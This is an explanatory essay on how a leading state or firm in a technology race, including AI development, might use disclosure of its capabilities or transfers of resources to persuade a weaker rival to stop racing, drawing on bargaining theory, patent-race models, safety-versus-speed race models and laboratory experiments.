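# Disclosing capabilities and transferring resources to stop a weaker rival from racing

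## What would it take for a weaker party to stop racing?

In a technology race, two or more parties, usually states or firms, compete to be the first to build something that will give its owner a large advantage. The party closer to building it is the leader, and the weaker party is the laggard. In the race for the atomic bomb during the Second World War, the United States turned out to be the leader and Germany the laggard, though nobody in Washington could be sure of that at the time.

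A leader can try to end a race early by persuading the laggard to drop out. It can either disclose its strength, so that the laggard sees how small its chance of catching up is, or make a transfer, which means giving the laggard money, technology, computing power or access in return for restraint. The theory behind both methods comes mostly from work on bargaining and the causes of war, and over the past decade researchers have applied it to the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

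### Why the laggard's exit can matter to everyone

The most obvious problem with a race is that it wastes resources. If the leader would have reached the technology anyway, much of the laggard's spending goes to repeating discoveries the leader has already made.

A larger worry is that racers may cut safety to get ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each trade speed against safety. A state with capability x that invests s in safety enters the race with performance x − s. If it wins, the technology works with probability s and causes a disaster that hits both sides with probability 1 − s. Investing more in safety therefore lowers a state's chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the same problem in an earlier model, "Racing to the precipice" (2016) by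 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which a firm that cuts its safety to get ahead gives its competitors a reason to cut theirs.

The party with the smaller chance of winning may also take the larger risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game among individuals is weak evidence about ministries or companies, but those organisations face the same incentive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) shortens the time available for safety research at each level of capability and draws labour away from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would promote secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

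Another danger is a preventive attack, in which one side strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power, and a technology that gives everything to whoever develops it first would produce such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI. If the laggard stops racing, the leader no longer needs to attack it, but the laggard still has a reason to attack because it still fears the leader's victory, perhaps more than before.

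### Basic concepts

The gap is how far the laggard's capability is behind the leader's. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI development, measures it in two ways. Calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the laggard's current capability. Catch-up time is how many months the leader could halt and still be ahead. Suppose a laboratory reaches a capability in December that its rival reached in January. Its calendar lag is eleven months, but if learning from the rival's discoveries would let it draw level in five months if the rival halted, its catch-up time is five months.

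The stakes are the difference between what a party gets if it wins and what it gets if it loses. They are low for two university groups working on the same minor theorem, since the loser can use the result as freely as the winner, and high for two states pursuing a decisive weapon. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium, assigns a payoff of 1 to a safe winner and 1 − W to the loser, so W measures the stakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same quantity in their model and call it enmity.

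How much a given gap matters depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Both models use a logistic function for this. If g is the gap in performance and m the decisiveness, then

P(laggard wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(m × g)).

When m is zero, each side is equally likely to win the race, and as m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches certainty. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an old one.

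Private information is what a party knows about its own capability or intentions that the other party does not. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war. The Japanese chief of staff, who knew far more about both armies, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. AI firms have similar private information because the systems they use internally can be more advanced than those they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this lag in its model of AI competition.

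A claim is credible if the listener has reason to believe it even though the speaker would gain from being believed. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) points out that true things are easier to prove than false ones. For example, a reputable doctor can vouch for a healthy man but not for a sick man who claims to be healthy. Verifiable disclosure is evidence of this sort, which a less capable party could not produce. Cheap talk is a claim that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that nobody can check. A costly signal falls between the two. It is an action that persuades because a party of another kind would lose too much by copying it, as when a government mobilises troops to show that it is willing to fight.

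Promises also need to be credible, but a doctor's certificate can't show what someone will do in the future. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. The seller can now believe him, because breaking the promise would bring his total cost above what the house is worth to him.

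Where no such device exists, the parties may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can convincingly promise not to. Neither man is hiding anything, and they distrust each other because each knows what the other would most like to do.

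A self-enforcing agreement is one that each side keeps, without an outside enforcer, because breaking it would leave that side worse off. Two neighbours who take turns driving each other to work have such an agreement, because if either stops, the other stops too, and both lose their free rides. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, notes that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement, which it can do only after discovering the violation. A long detection lag (the time between a party's action and its rival learning of it) therefore lets a cheat enjoy both the benefits of the agreement and the gains from breaking it.

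### A race in numbers

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, racing costs the laggard 20, and a laggard that stays out gets 0. If the gap is small, the laggard wins with probability 0.4, so racing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = +20. If the gap is large, it wins with probability 0.1, so racing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10. (With the logistic function above and the same decisiveness in both cases, these odds imply that the large gap is a little over five times the small one.)

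The laggard does not know which case it is in. If it believes that the gap is large with probability q, racing is worth

(1 − q) × 20 + q × (−10) = 20 − 30q.

This falls to zero at q = 2/3. Below that the laggard races, and once q exceeds 2/3 it does better to stop.

The leader races in any case, and is certain to win if the laggard stops. When the gap is small, the laggard's exit raises the leader's chance of winning from 0.6 to 1, a gain worth 40 to the leader. When the gap is large, the chance rises only from 0.9 to 1, a gain worth 10. The leader therefore gains more from the laggard's exit when its lead is small, which gives it a motive to exaggerate its lead.

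Disclosure changes q, the probability the laggard assigns to the gap being large. A laggard that thinks a large and a small gap equally likely expects +5 from racing, so it races. Good evidence of a large gap raises q above 2/3, and the laggard stops without receiving a transfer. Honest evidence of a small gap lowers q and can lead a laggard to race when it otherwise wouldn't have.

A transfer raises what the laggard gets by staying out, without changing q. If the leader offers T, the laggard does better to accept when T is greater than 20 − 30q. At even odds (q = 0.5), any transfer above 5 is enough. If the laggard knows that the gap is small, it needs more than 20, but its exit is then worth 40 to the leader, so any transfer between 20 and 40 leaves both better off. Disclosure and transfers can also work together, because each rise in q reduces the transfer the laggard needs to stay out.

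That room for a bargain exists because fighting costs both sides money in Fearon's example. Two people are dividing $100, and either can instead start a fight that costs each of them $20 and that each is equally likely to win. The fight is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. In the race, the corresponding loss is the laggard's 20, which nobody spends if the laggard stops.

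Fearon gives two main explanations for why rational parties still fight, or race. They may have private information and incentives to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Disclosure is meant to address the first problem. A transfer can still run into the second, even when both parties know all the facts.

### The promises behind each method

Four promises are in play, and the example shows what hangs on each.

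- The evidence is true. Disclosure rests on this. A leader with a small gap gains 40 if it can pass for one with a large gap, so a sensible laggard ignores any evidence that such a leader could also have produced.
- The laggard will stay out. After a convincing disclosure the laggard keeps this promise for its own sake, as long as q stays above 2/3. After a payment it may not. A laggard that knows the gap is small and has already pocketed 25 still gains 20 by racing.
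- The leader will keep giving. Instalments take care of the laggard's temptation to pocket the money and race, but they create one for the leader, which can stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to return.
- The winner will not abuse its victory. This promise bears on both methods, because a laggard that stops has lost the race and must live with the winner.

The last promise works by lowering the stakes, which are the difference between winning and losing. If the laggard trusts the leader to share the benefits, so that losing leaves it with 50 instead of 0, the stakes fall to 50. Racing is then no better than staying out even when the gap is small, since 0.4 × 50 only equals the cost of 20. If the laggard instead expects losing to leave it with −50, the stakes rise to 150, racing is worth 40 − 45q more than staying out, and the threshold for q rises from 2/3 to 8/9. Once the stakes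 pass 200, no evidence about the gap can stop the laggard, because even a 0.1 chance of winning is worth more than the cost of racing.

Such promises can hold if the transfer leaves the laggard able to retaliate. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a self-enforcing agreement in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

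### Good reasons to continue

Racing can be a reasonable choice for a laggard. A 0.4 chance of winning is substantial, and research involves enough luck that the weaker team sometimes gets there first. Research can also produce useful by-products whether or not the laggard wins. If these are worth 15, racing is worth 35 − 30q, which stays positive even when the laggard is certain that the gap is large.

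The weaker party may also have sound reasons to fear the winner. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world", and a government that believes this will see little value in compensation for losing. The degree of hostility between the two sides also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy risky technologies, and finds that a laggard in only moderate conflict with the leader does not use such a technology unless it catches up.

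A weaker party that stops racing can also lose the means to resist later demands. Fearon recounts that Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union before the Winter War of 1939, in large part because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more. A research programme may be worth as much to the weaker party as those islands were to Finland, because only the threat to resume racing obliges the leader to bargain.

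Whether the rest of the world is safer when the weaker party stops depends on who is ahead. The scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the weaker party's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate, but if the leader were careless and the weaker party careful, the weaker party's knowledge would grow faster.

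## Does learning the true gap calm a race or start one?

If the laggard learns the true size of the gap and believes it, a race can become less or more likely, depending on what the laggard believed before. In the example above, a laggard that thinks a large gap and a small one equally likely (q = 0.5) races. Once it knows the truth, it races only if the gap is small, so the chance of a race falls from 1 to 0.5. A laggard that is 80% sure the gap is large (q = 0.8) stays out while it is unsure, because racing is worth 20 − 30 × 0.8 = −4 to it. Disclosure leads it to race if the gap turns out to be small, which raises the chance of a race from 0 to 0.2.

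With full disclosure, the chance of a race is always 1 − q. Whether disclosure calms a race or starts one depends on what the laggard would have done without knowing the gap. If q is below 2/3, the laggard would have raced, so learning the gap can only calm it. It would have stayed out if q were above 2/3, and in that case disclosure can only start a race.

Learning the true gap helps the laggard in both cases, because it then races only when racing is worthwhile. Its expected payoff rises from 5 to 10 at q = 0.5 and from 0 to 4 at q = 0.8. The leader benefits only at q = 0.5, where the laggard would otherwise have raced and the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.75 to 0.8. At q = 0.8, the laggard would otherwise have stayed out, so the leader's chance falls from 1 to 0.92. Whether the leader would choose to disclose anything therefore depends partly on what it expects the laggard to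 do without the information.

### Why a laggard may give up

The example simply assigns the laggard a chance of winning. Economists have asked where that chance comes from in patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes most of the reward. They have found that a laggard may quit even when its odds are almost as good as the leader's.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that each pay a fixed amount for every month of research. A firm's chance of making the discovery each month rises with its experience. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to profit on average if it researches alone, but if both continue until one succeeds, both lose money on average. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other.

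Research loses money while a firm is inexperienced and becomes profitable later. Once a firm has enough experience, continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. The firm that started first reaches this point first, and from then on it stays in whatever its rival does. The rival, which has not yet reached that point, would lose money by continuing, so it has to quit. It can foresee this, and any research it did before quitting would cost more than it can expect to earn, so it does better not to start.

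A one-day head start is enough for this result, which economists call ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar conclusion in a different model. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition can change its behaviour only in the first stage.

In races like these, a laggard has reason to quit once it learns that it is behind and that the leader can stay ahead, even if the gap is small. This holds only if the two firms can't both expect to make money by staying in, since otherwise neither would have a reason to leave.

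### How leapfrogging keeps a laggard in

The result changes if the laggard can leapfrog the leader, meaning that it can become the favourite and not merely win by luck at the end. Fudenberg and colleagues show one way this can happen by splitting research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention, such as a workable concept, before it can develop a patentable design. If the less experienced firm makes the preliminary invention first, its chance of winning jumps above its rival's, perhaps by enough that the former leader quits. Depending on the costs, the laggard in such a race may give up at once, compete for a limited time and then give up, or stay in until its rival completes the first stage.

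Leapfrogging can also happen when each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. In another version of the model, each firm chooses in every period to advance zero, one or two steps towards a finish line, without seeing its rival's current choice. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. If the firms are level and near the finish, both take two steps. If one is two or more steps behind, it quits, and the leader continues one step at a time. If one is exactly one step behind, both firms have to keep their choices unpredictable.

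For example, suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5, and a sprint of two steps costs 20. The leader is one step from the finish and the laggard is two. If the leader expected the laggard to quit, it would take a single step. But then the laggard could sprint, tie, and collect half the prize for 20. If the leader were sure to sprint, the laggard would quit, and the leader would have spent 15 more than it needed to. In equilibrium, the leader takes a single step 40% of the time, which makes the laggard's sprint worth 0.4 × 50 − 20 = 0, the same as quitting. The laggard quits 70% of the time, which makes the leader's single step worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 5 = 80, the same as sprinting. The laggard draws level with probability 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%.

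In this model, raising the value of the patent makes firms compete harder when they are level or one step apart, but has no effect on a firm two steps behind. The laggard in the opening example is harder to discourage because it keeps a 0.1 chance of winning even when the gap is large. Evidence of a lead therefore does less to discourage a rival when the research involves more luck.

Progress in most real research is quite uncertain. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), also by Harris and Vickers, models races with this uncertainty. In the model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap closes. News that the gap is smaller than people thought would then intensify the race, even if nobody had been about to quit.

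### When the rivals can cut corners

A party that stays in a race may also respond to news about the gap by changing how much safety it gives up. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the report behind their 2016 article, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set up the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues later extended. Both models use capability x, safety s and performance x − s, where s is the chance that the winner's technology works without a disaster, but in the 2013 model the team with the highest performance always wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η is the enmity between them.

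Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap g. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − g. Winning that way is worth s − g to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η) × s. The leader can therefore keep the laggard from overtaking as long as the second is at least as large as the first, which means that its safety can be no higher than

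s = g / η.

With enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. At the same enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still win if the gap is 0.5 or more, but it chooses a safety level close to zero if the gap is close to zero.

When each team knows only its own capability, it can't base its safety level on the actual gap. It instead chooses according to how strong it is compared with the rivals it might face. Weak teams cut corners because they expect to be behind. With two teams, a team with capability x and enmity η chooses a safety level of x / (1 + η) in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a capability of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2, even if its rival is so far ahead that cutting safety is useless, or so weak that cutting safety is unnecessary.

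Public information therefore removes some risks and creates others. Which effect is larger depends on enmity and on μ, the top of the range from which the model draws each team's capability. A high μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. For two teams, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (η) | Range of capability (μ) | Neither team knows even its own capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
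|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When capabilities vary widely, secrecy is safer than openness. Under secrecy, a disaster requires the winner to be weak, which means both teams must be weak. Doubling μ when it is already large makes this a quarter as likely. Under openness, a disaster requires the teams to be close in capability, and the same doubling makes this only about half as likely.

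The abstract of the report goes further, claiming that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. The first row of the table is a counterexample, as the body of the report acknowledges. The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but a leader can't bring that about by keeping quiet, because the laggard already knows its own. The last two columns are therefore the relevant comparison for a leader deciding whether to disclose.

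### What luck changes

In a real race, the better performer can lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same choice between speed and safety but add luck through the logistic function introduced earlier. A competitor that leads by 0.2 in performance wins 73% of the time when decisiveness, m, is 5, and 98% when m is 20.

Decisiveness (m) determines whether lowering safety is worthwhile. Two states with equal capability, full safety and enmity of 0.9 each have an expected payoff of 0.55. If one lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 when m = 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 52%, and its payoff falls to 0.52. When m = 20, its chance rises to 88% and its payoff to 0.80. Its rival has the same incentive, and if both lower their safety, they are level again but less safe.

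In most of the settings that Emery-Xu and colleagues examine, public information is safer than private information because it stops weak states from cutting corners on safety in races they are unlikely to win. The exception is a highly decisive race. At m = 20, giving up 0.01 of safety raises a state's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points if the two states are level, but by only about a third of a point if that state trails by 0.2 in performance. High decisiveness therefore makes it much more important to know whether a race is close, and makes a close race much more dangerous. At m = 5, the gains are 1.25 points and 1 point, so states that discover they are close have less reason to give up safety.

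As decisiveness falls, close rivals with public information raise their safety quickly. States with private information respond more slowly because they must allow for the whole range of rivals they might face, most of whom are not close. This difference changes which case is more dangerous. In the paper's main illustration, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at about m = 6.

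That is not an extreme value. At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. The average capability gap between two states in this illustration is 0.48, and a performance lead of that size would win about 95% of the time. But the extra danger from openness doesn't keep growing with m. As m increases without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of about 49% at the same μ and enmity, whether information is private or public. With a wider range of capabilities, openness would remain more dangerous than privacy.

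Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough that the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness. If they are right, the same disclosure could calm a race early on but make it more dangerous near the end.

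Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to persuading a laggard to stop. First, each state has a fixed budget and must stay in the race, so a discouraged laggard can become more careful but can't leave. Second, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster in the basic version. When the loser's safety matters as well, the risk is higher whether information is absent, private or public, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and the loser, usually the weaker state, tends to be less careful. A laggard with almost no chance of winning can still do harm if it keeps testing.

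### The laggard that gambles

A laggard that knows it is behind can also become more reckless. Stafford and colleagues model two states that can see each other's progress. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In each period, it has some chance of moving up a level and can either deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. At the top level, the technology is safe and always works. Below that, a state runs the greatest risk of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a smaller risk if it deploys a version one level below its knowledge.

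In one of the paper's illustrations, a laggard at the lowest level has only one version to deploy, which carries an 11% risk. If the laggard catches up, it can achieve the same performance at a 1% risk, so catching up gives it a reason to be careful that it didn't have before.

A simplified model shows when the laggard will gamble. In it, winning is worth 0 to the laggard, losing −η and a disaster −1, and the laggard is sure to lose if it waits.

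- With enmity of 0.5 and a 30% chance that its technology wins, deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.59 × 0.5 = −0.405. Waiting is worth −0.5, so the laggard gambles.
- If the technology has only a 5% chance of winning, deploying is worth −0.53 and the laggard waits.
- If the chance is 30% but enmity is only 0.2, deploying is worth −0.228 and waiting −0.2, so it again waits.

The full model has the same pattern. A laggard gambles when enmity is high and even its less advanced technology is reasonably effective. In that case, overall risk is higher with a gap than with a tie. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win, a gap is safer than a tie. The leader may respond to a dangerous laggard by taking greater risks to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

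Stafford and colleagues disagree with Emery-Xu and colleagues because the two models differ on whether a party can win with technology it has not mastered. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that is far behind in a decisive race has almost no chance of winning, however much safety it gives up. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that deploys has a chance of winning that depends mainly on its own technology, if the leader has not already won. A half-understood cyberweapon might work well enough to justify the risk of deploying it, but a bomb with too little uranium would not.

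This is leapfrogging again, except that the laggard takes risks as well as spending money to get ahead. To discourage such a laggard, a leader would have to show that even a reckless attempt would fail, which is harder than showing that it is ahead. Stafford and colleagues suggest that the world might be safer if such a laggard either caught up or fell further behind, but they warn against treating that as a general rule.

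The laggard in their model can't save money by quitting either, because knowledge grows at no cost. The authors expect that if one side could give up, effort and corner-cutting would peak when it was close to doing so. If so, evidence that almost convinces a laggard to give up might be worse than no evidence.

### What people do when they can see the gap

Laboratory contests offer some support for the idea that laggards give up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) turned the step-by-step race of Fudenberg and colleagues into an experiment. They paired participants at random for a series of races, started some pairs level and others with one participant ahead, and varied the distance to the finish. Participants could see both positions. They also gained an extra point of knowledge whenever both invested in the same round, to represent what firms learn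 from each other.

Participants who were level made the most effort on average, leaders made less, and followers made the least, as the theory predicts. But followers did not give up as completely as the theory requires. Races that started with a clear leader lost less efficiency than races between equals, though they still lost some, whereas the theory predicts no wasted effort in equilibrium.

Earlier experiments, which Kassab and Xie summarise, gave mixed results. In a 2018 study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, stronger competition led firms that were level to invest more and laggards to invest less. In Daniel Zizzo's 2002 test of the 1987 model by Harris and Vickers, leaders did not invest more than followers, and investment did not respond to the gap as the model predicts. The model already allows for luck in research, so luck alone doesn't explain why the followers kept going. In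 a 2005 experiment by Damiano Silipo, players could cooperate. Those who started level were more likely to do so than those who started apart, but stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

Participants in these contests could not endanger themselves by going faster. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han added that danger in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their main analysis covers 338people, recruited online and matched in pairs, who played companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units.

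A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play Safe more often than those facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. After seeing these results, the researchers carried out the exploratory analysis that produced the finding in the paper's title.

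That finding also depends on the choice of regression. In one that adjusted for what each participant did in the first round, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05). Without that adjustment, the reduction was about a fifth (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. In simpler regressions, which assume that a player's position has the same effect whatever the players did last, those further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe, though neither estimate reached the 0.05 threshold. One possible reason for the reversal is that playing Unsafe helps a player get ahead, so the leaders included many people who had been choosing it all along.

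The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if they had seen the other player choose it. This result held across the regressions, but it too was exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating it as causal. If it carries over to real races, a leader that reveals its strength along with evidence that it has been cutting corners could provoke the laggard to cut corners too, whatever the laggard concludes about the gap.

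Every participant could see both positions throughout, and nobody could leave the race. A direct test of disclosure would hide the gap from some pairs, reveal it to others, and let the trailing player take a smaller, certain payment for dropping out.

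## Will a leader reveal its strength, and will it be believed?

The participants in those experiments could see the gap. In a real race, the laggard has to judge much of it from what the leader chooses to reveal, and the leader has an interest in what the laggard concludes.

### Why a narrow lead is a reason to bluff

In the opening example, the laggard's exit is worth 10 to a leader that is far ahead and 40 to one that is barely ahead. Suppose the leader can only make a claim, such as "we are two years ahead of you". It would say this in either case, because it gives up nothing by doing so, so the laggard learns nothing and keeps its original belief. Ewerhart and Lareida, in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, study contests in which both sides use up resources competing and luck affects the result. They find that the players always ignore such unverified claims, known as cheap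 talk. This holds even if a trustworthy third party passes the claim on, because a third party that hasn't inspected anything can confirm only what the leader said.

An unverified claim can be credible when the speaker has no reason to mislead. If two governments are arming only because each fears that the other will, each benefits from showing the other that it is peaceful. But when only one side can win the prize, a leader that is barely ahead wants the laggard to misjudge the gap.

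Backing the claim with a more expensive display doesn't help the leader if the display costs the same whatever the gap. If it costs 8, the leader would pay whether the gap is large or small, so the laggard learns nothing about the gap. If it costs 25, only a leader that is barely ahead would pay that much to get the laggard to leave the race. A laggard that saw such a display should, if anything, conclude that the gap is small.

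A display works as a costly signal only if it costs less than 10 for a leader that is far ahead and more than 40 for one that is barely ahead. For example, a leader with a finished system might demonstrate it in public for 5, while a leader without one would have to spend 60 hiring people to do the system's work behind the scenes.

Faking the display must therefore take at least four times the resources of an honest display. That factor is the ratio of the laggard's chances of winning, which are 0.4 when the gap is small and 0.1 when it is large. A leader that is further ahead has more discouraging evidence but less reason to spend resources on showing it, because it gains less from the laggard's exit. If a large gap left the laggard with a chance of only 0.01, its exit would be worth just 1 to the leader, and the factor would be 40.

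This changes if the leader also wants to avoid the costs of racing. Suppose the laggard's exit saves the leader 30, perhaps because the leader no longer has to rush its testing. The exit is then worth 40 to a leader that is far ahead and 70 to one that is barely ahead, so a display can be credible if faking it costs twice as much as making it honestly.

If disclosure is verifiable, these calculations no longer matter, because a leader that is barely ahead can't produce the evidence that a stronger leader could. Leaders can sometimes provide such evidence easily. During difficult negotiations with Russia in 1887, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, cites this among several examples of leaders and soldiers who credibly revealed their capabilities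 without giving up much. Bismarck had a signed document to show, but a research lead consists partly of discoveries that the leader expects to make next year and can't yet show.

### Why silence can look like weakness

When a leader can prove its lead, the laggard can also learn something if the leader chooses not to. Suppose the lead is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 months, each equally likely. The leader can prove the exact figure without any downside, the laggard knows this, and the leader always benefits if the laggard's estimate goes up.

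1. If the leader never disclosed anything, the laggard would estimate the average, 3 months. A leader with a lead of 4 or 5 months would do better to prove it.
2. The laggard can work this out, so it takes silence to mean a lead of 1, 2 or 3 months and estimates 2. A leader with a lead of 3 months would now do better to prove it.
3. Silence then means 1 or 2 months, and the laggard estimates 1.5. A leader with a lead of 2 months would prove it too.
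4. Only a leader with a lead of 1 month has nothing to gain from disclosure, so the laggard takes silence to mean exactly that.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, which economists call unravelling, in 1981. They showed that all the evidence comes out if the sender can prove any true claim, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019).

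The argument holds only if the leader gains from every increase in the laggard's estimate of the gap. That isn't so in the opening example, because the laggard either races or stops. If it is already 80% sure that the gap is large, it stops without any evidence. A leader that is far ahead then has no need to prove its lead, so a leader that is barely ahead can also stay silent without causing the laggard to race. But if the laggard has come to expect proof from any leader that is far ahead, it will treat silence as a sign of a small gap and race. Both patterns are stable, so how the laggard interprets silence can depend on what the two sides are used to.

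Unravelling can also stop partway if providing proof is burdensome. Suppose it is as bad for the leader as a fall of 1.2 months in the laggard's estimate. With a lead of 5 months, disclosure is worth 5 − 1.2 = 3.8, which is better than the 3 from silence. Once the laggard expects a leader 5 months ahead to disclose, its estimate for a silent leader falls to 2.5 months, so disclosure is also worthwhile at 4 months. The estimate then falls to 2. With a lead of 3 months, disclosure is worth only 1.8, so the leader stays silent. The laggard can therefore infer only that a silent leader is no more than 3 months ahead.

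The laggard may also be unsure whether the leader has any proof to show. In a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, which Jiang describes, a sender with evidence can pretend to have none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leader in the example has no proof. If the leader stays silent, the laggard will estimate the lead at about 2.6 months, because many silent leaders have longer leads that they can't prove. A leader that has proof therefore does better to stay silent if its lead is 1 or 2 months and to show the proof if its lead is 3 months or more.

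A leader may also be able to omit part of its evidence. Jiang gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it seeks outside investors. The investors don't know when it started trading, so the manager can leave out a bad first year. In equilibrium, though, the manager doesn't always drop every early loss that makes the record look worse. If every fund with more bad weeks than good ones showed nothing, investors would take an empty record as a very bad sign, and a fund with a slightly poor record would do better to show all of it. Similarly, a technology leader that publishes a few successful tests may leave the laggard wondering how many others failed, so a long, continuous record with some failures can be as convincing as a short, flawless one.

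Even the strongest leader may say nothing about its strength when the laggard has other information about it. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) describes countersignalling, in which people of medium quality send a signal to distinguish themselves from those of low quality, while people of high quality send none. People of high quality can do this because the audience already has rough evidence about everyone, which is unlikely to make them look poor. If a laggard already uses the leader's products and finds them far better than its own, an elaborate demonstration could make the leader's position look less secure.

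The evidence can also help the laggard catch up. Suppose the leader in the opening example proves that the gap is large, but the proof reveals enough about the leader's methods to raise the laggard's chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.25. Racing is now worth 0.25 × 100 − 20 = +5 to the laggard, so it races even though it believes the evidence. Disclosure that helps the laggard a little can still stop it from racing, as long as its chance of winning stays below 0.2.

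### Reasons to hide strength

A capability can lose its value once the rival knows about it. If a government proves that it can read its rival's messages, the rival will change its codes. If it reveals a flaw it could use to attack a computer system, the system's owner can fix the flaw. A government with such a capability has to compare what it would gain from discouraging the rival now with what it would lose if the rivalry later turned into a fight. It has much less reason to hide an advantage that the rival couldn't counter, such as a larger industrial base.

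A rival that knows what it faces can also prepare for it. In late September 1950, the North Korean army could no longer resist the United Nations forces. American officials were deciding whether to continue into North Korea, and were mainly unsure what China would do. China feigned weakness by moving its troops into Korea secretly, and the forces advancing north were poorly prepared for them. A public show of strength might have persuaded the Americans to stop at the border, but if it had failed, the Chinese troops would have faced an enemy that was ready for them.

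States can create uncertainty about their strength even when they start with no secrets. Suppose two governments decide how much to arm before they negotiate, and neither can see what the other has bought. If each is certain that the other has armed, they'll settle peacefully on terms that reflect this. But then either government could save its money by not arming and still get the same terms, since its rival can't see the difference. If the rival expects this, it will offer worse terms, and the government would do better to arm and risk a fight. As with the leader and laggard one step apart in the patent race, neither choice is stable if the other side can predict it. So each government makes its choice unpredictable, and they sometimes fight because one of them guesses wrong about the other.

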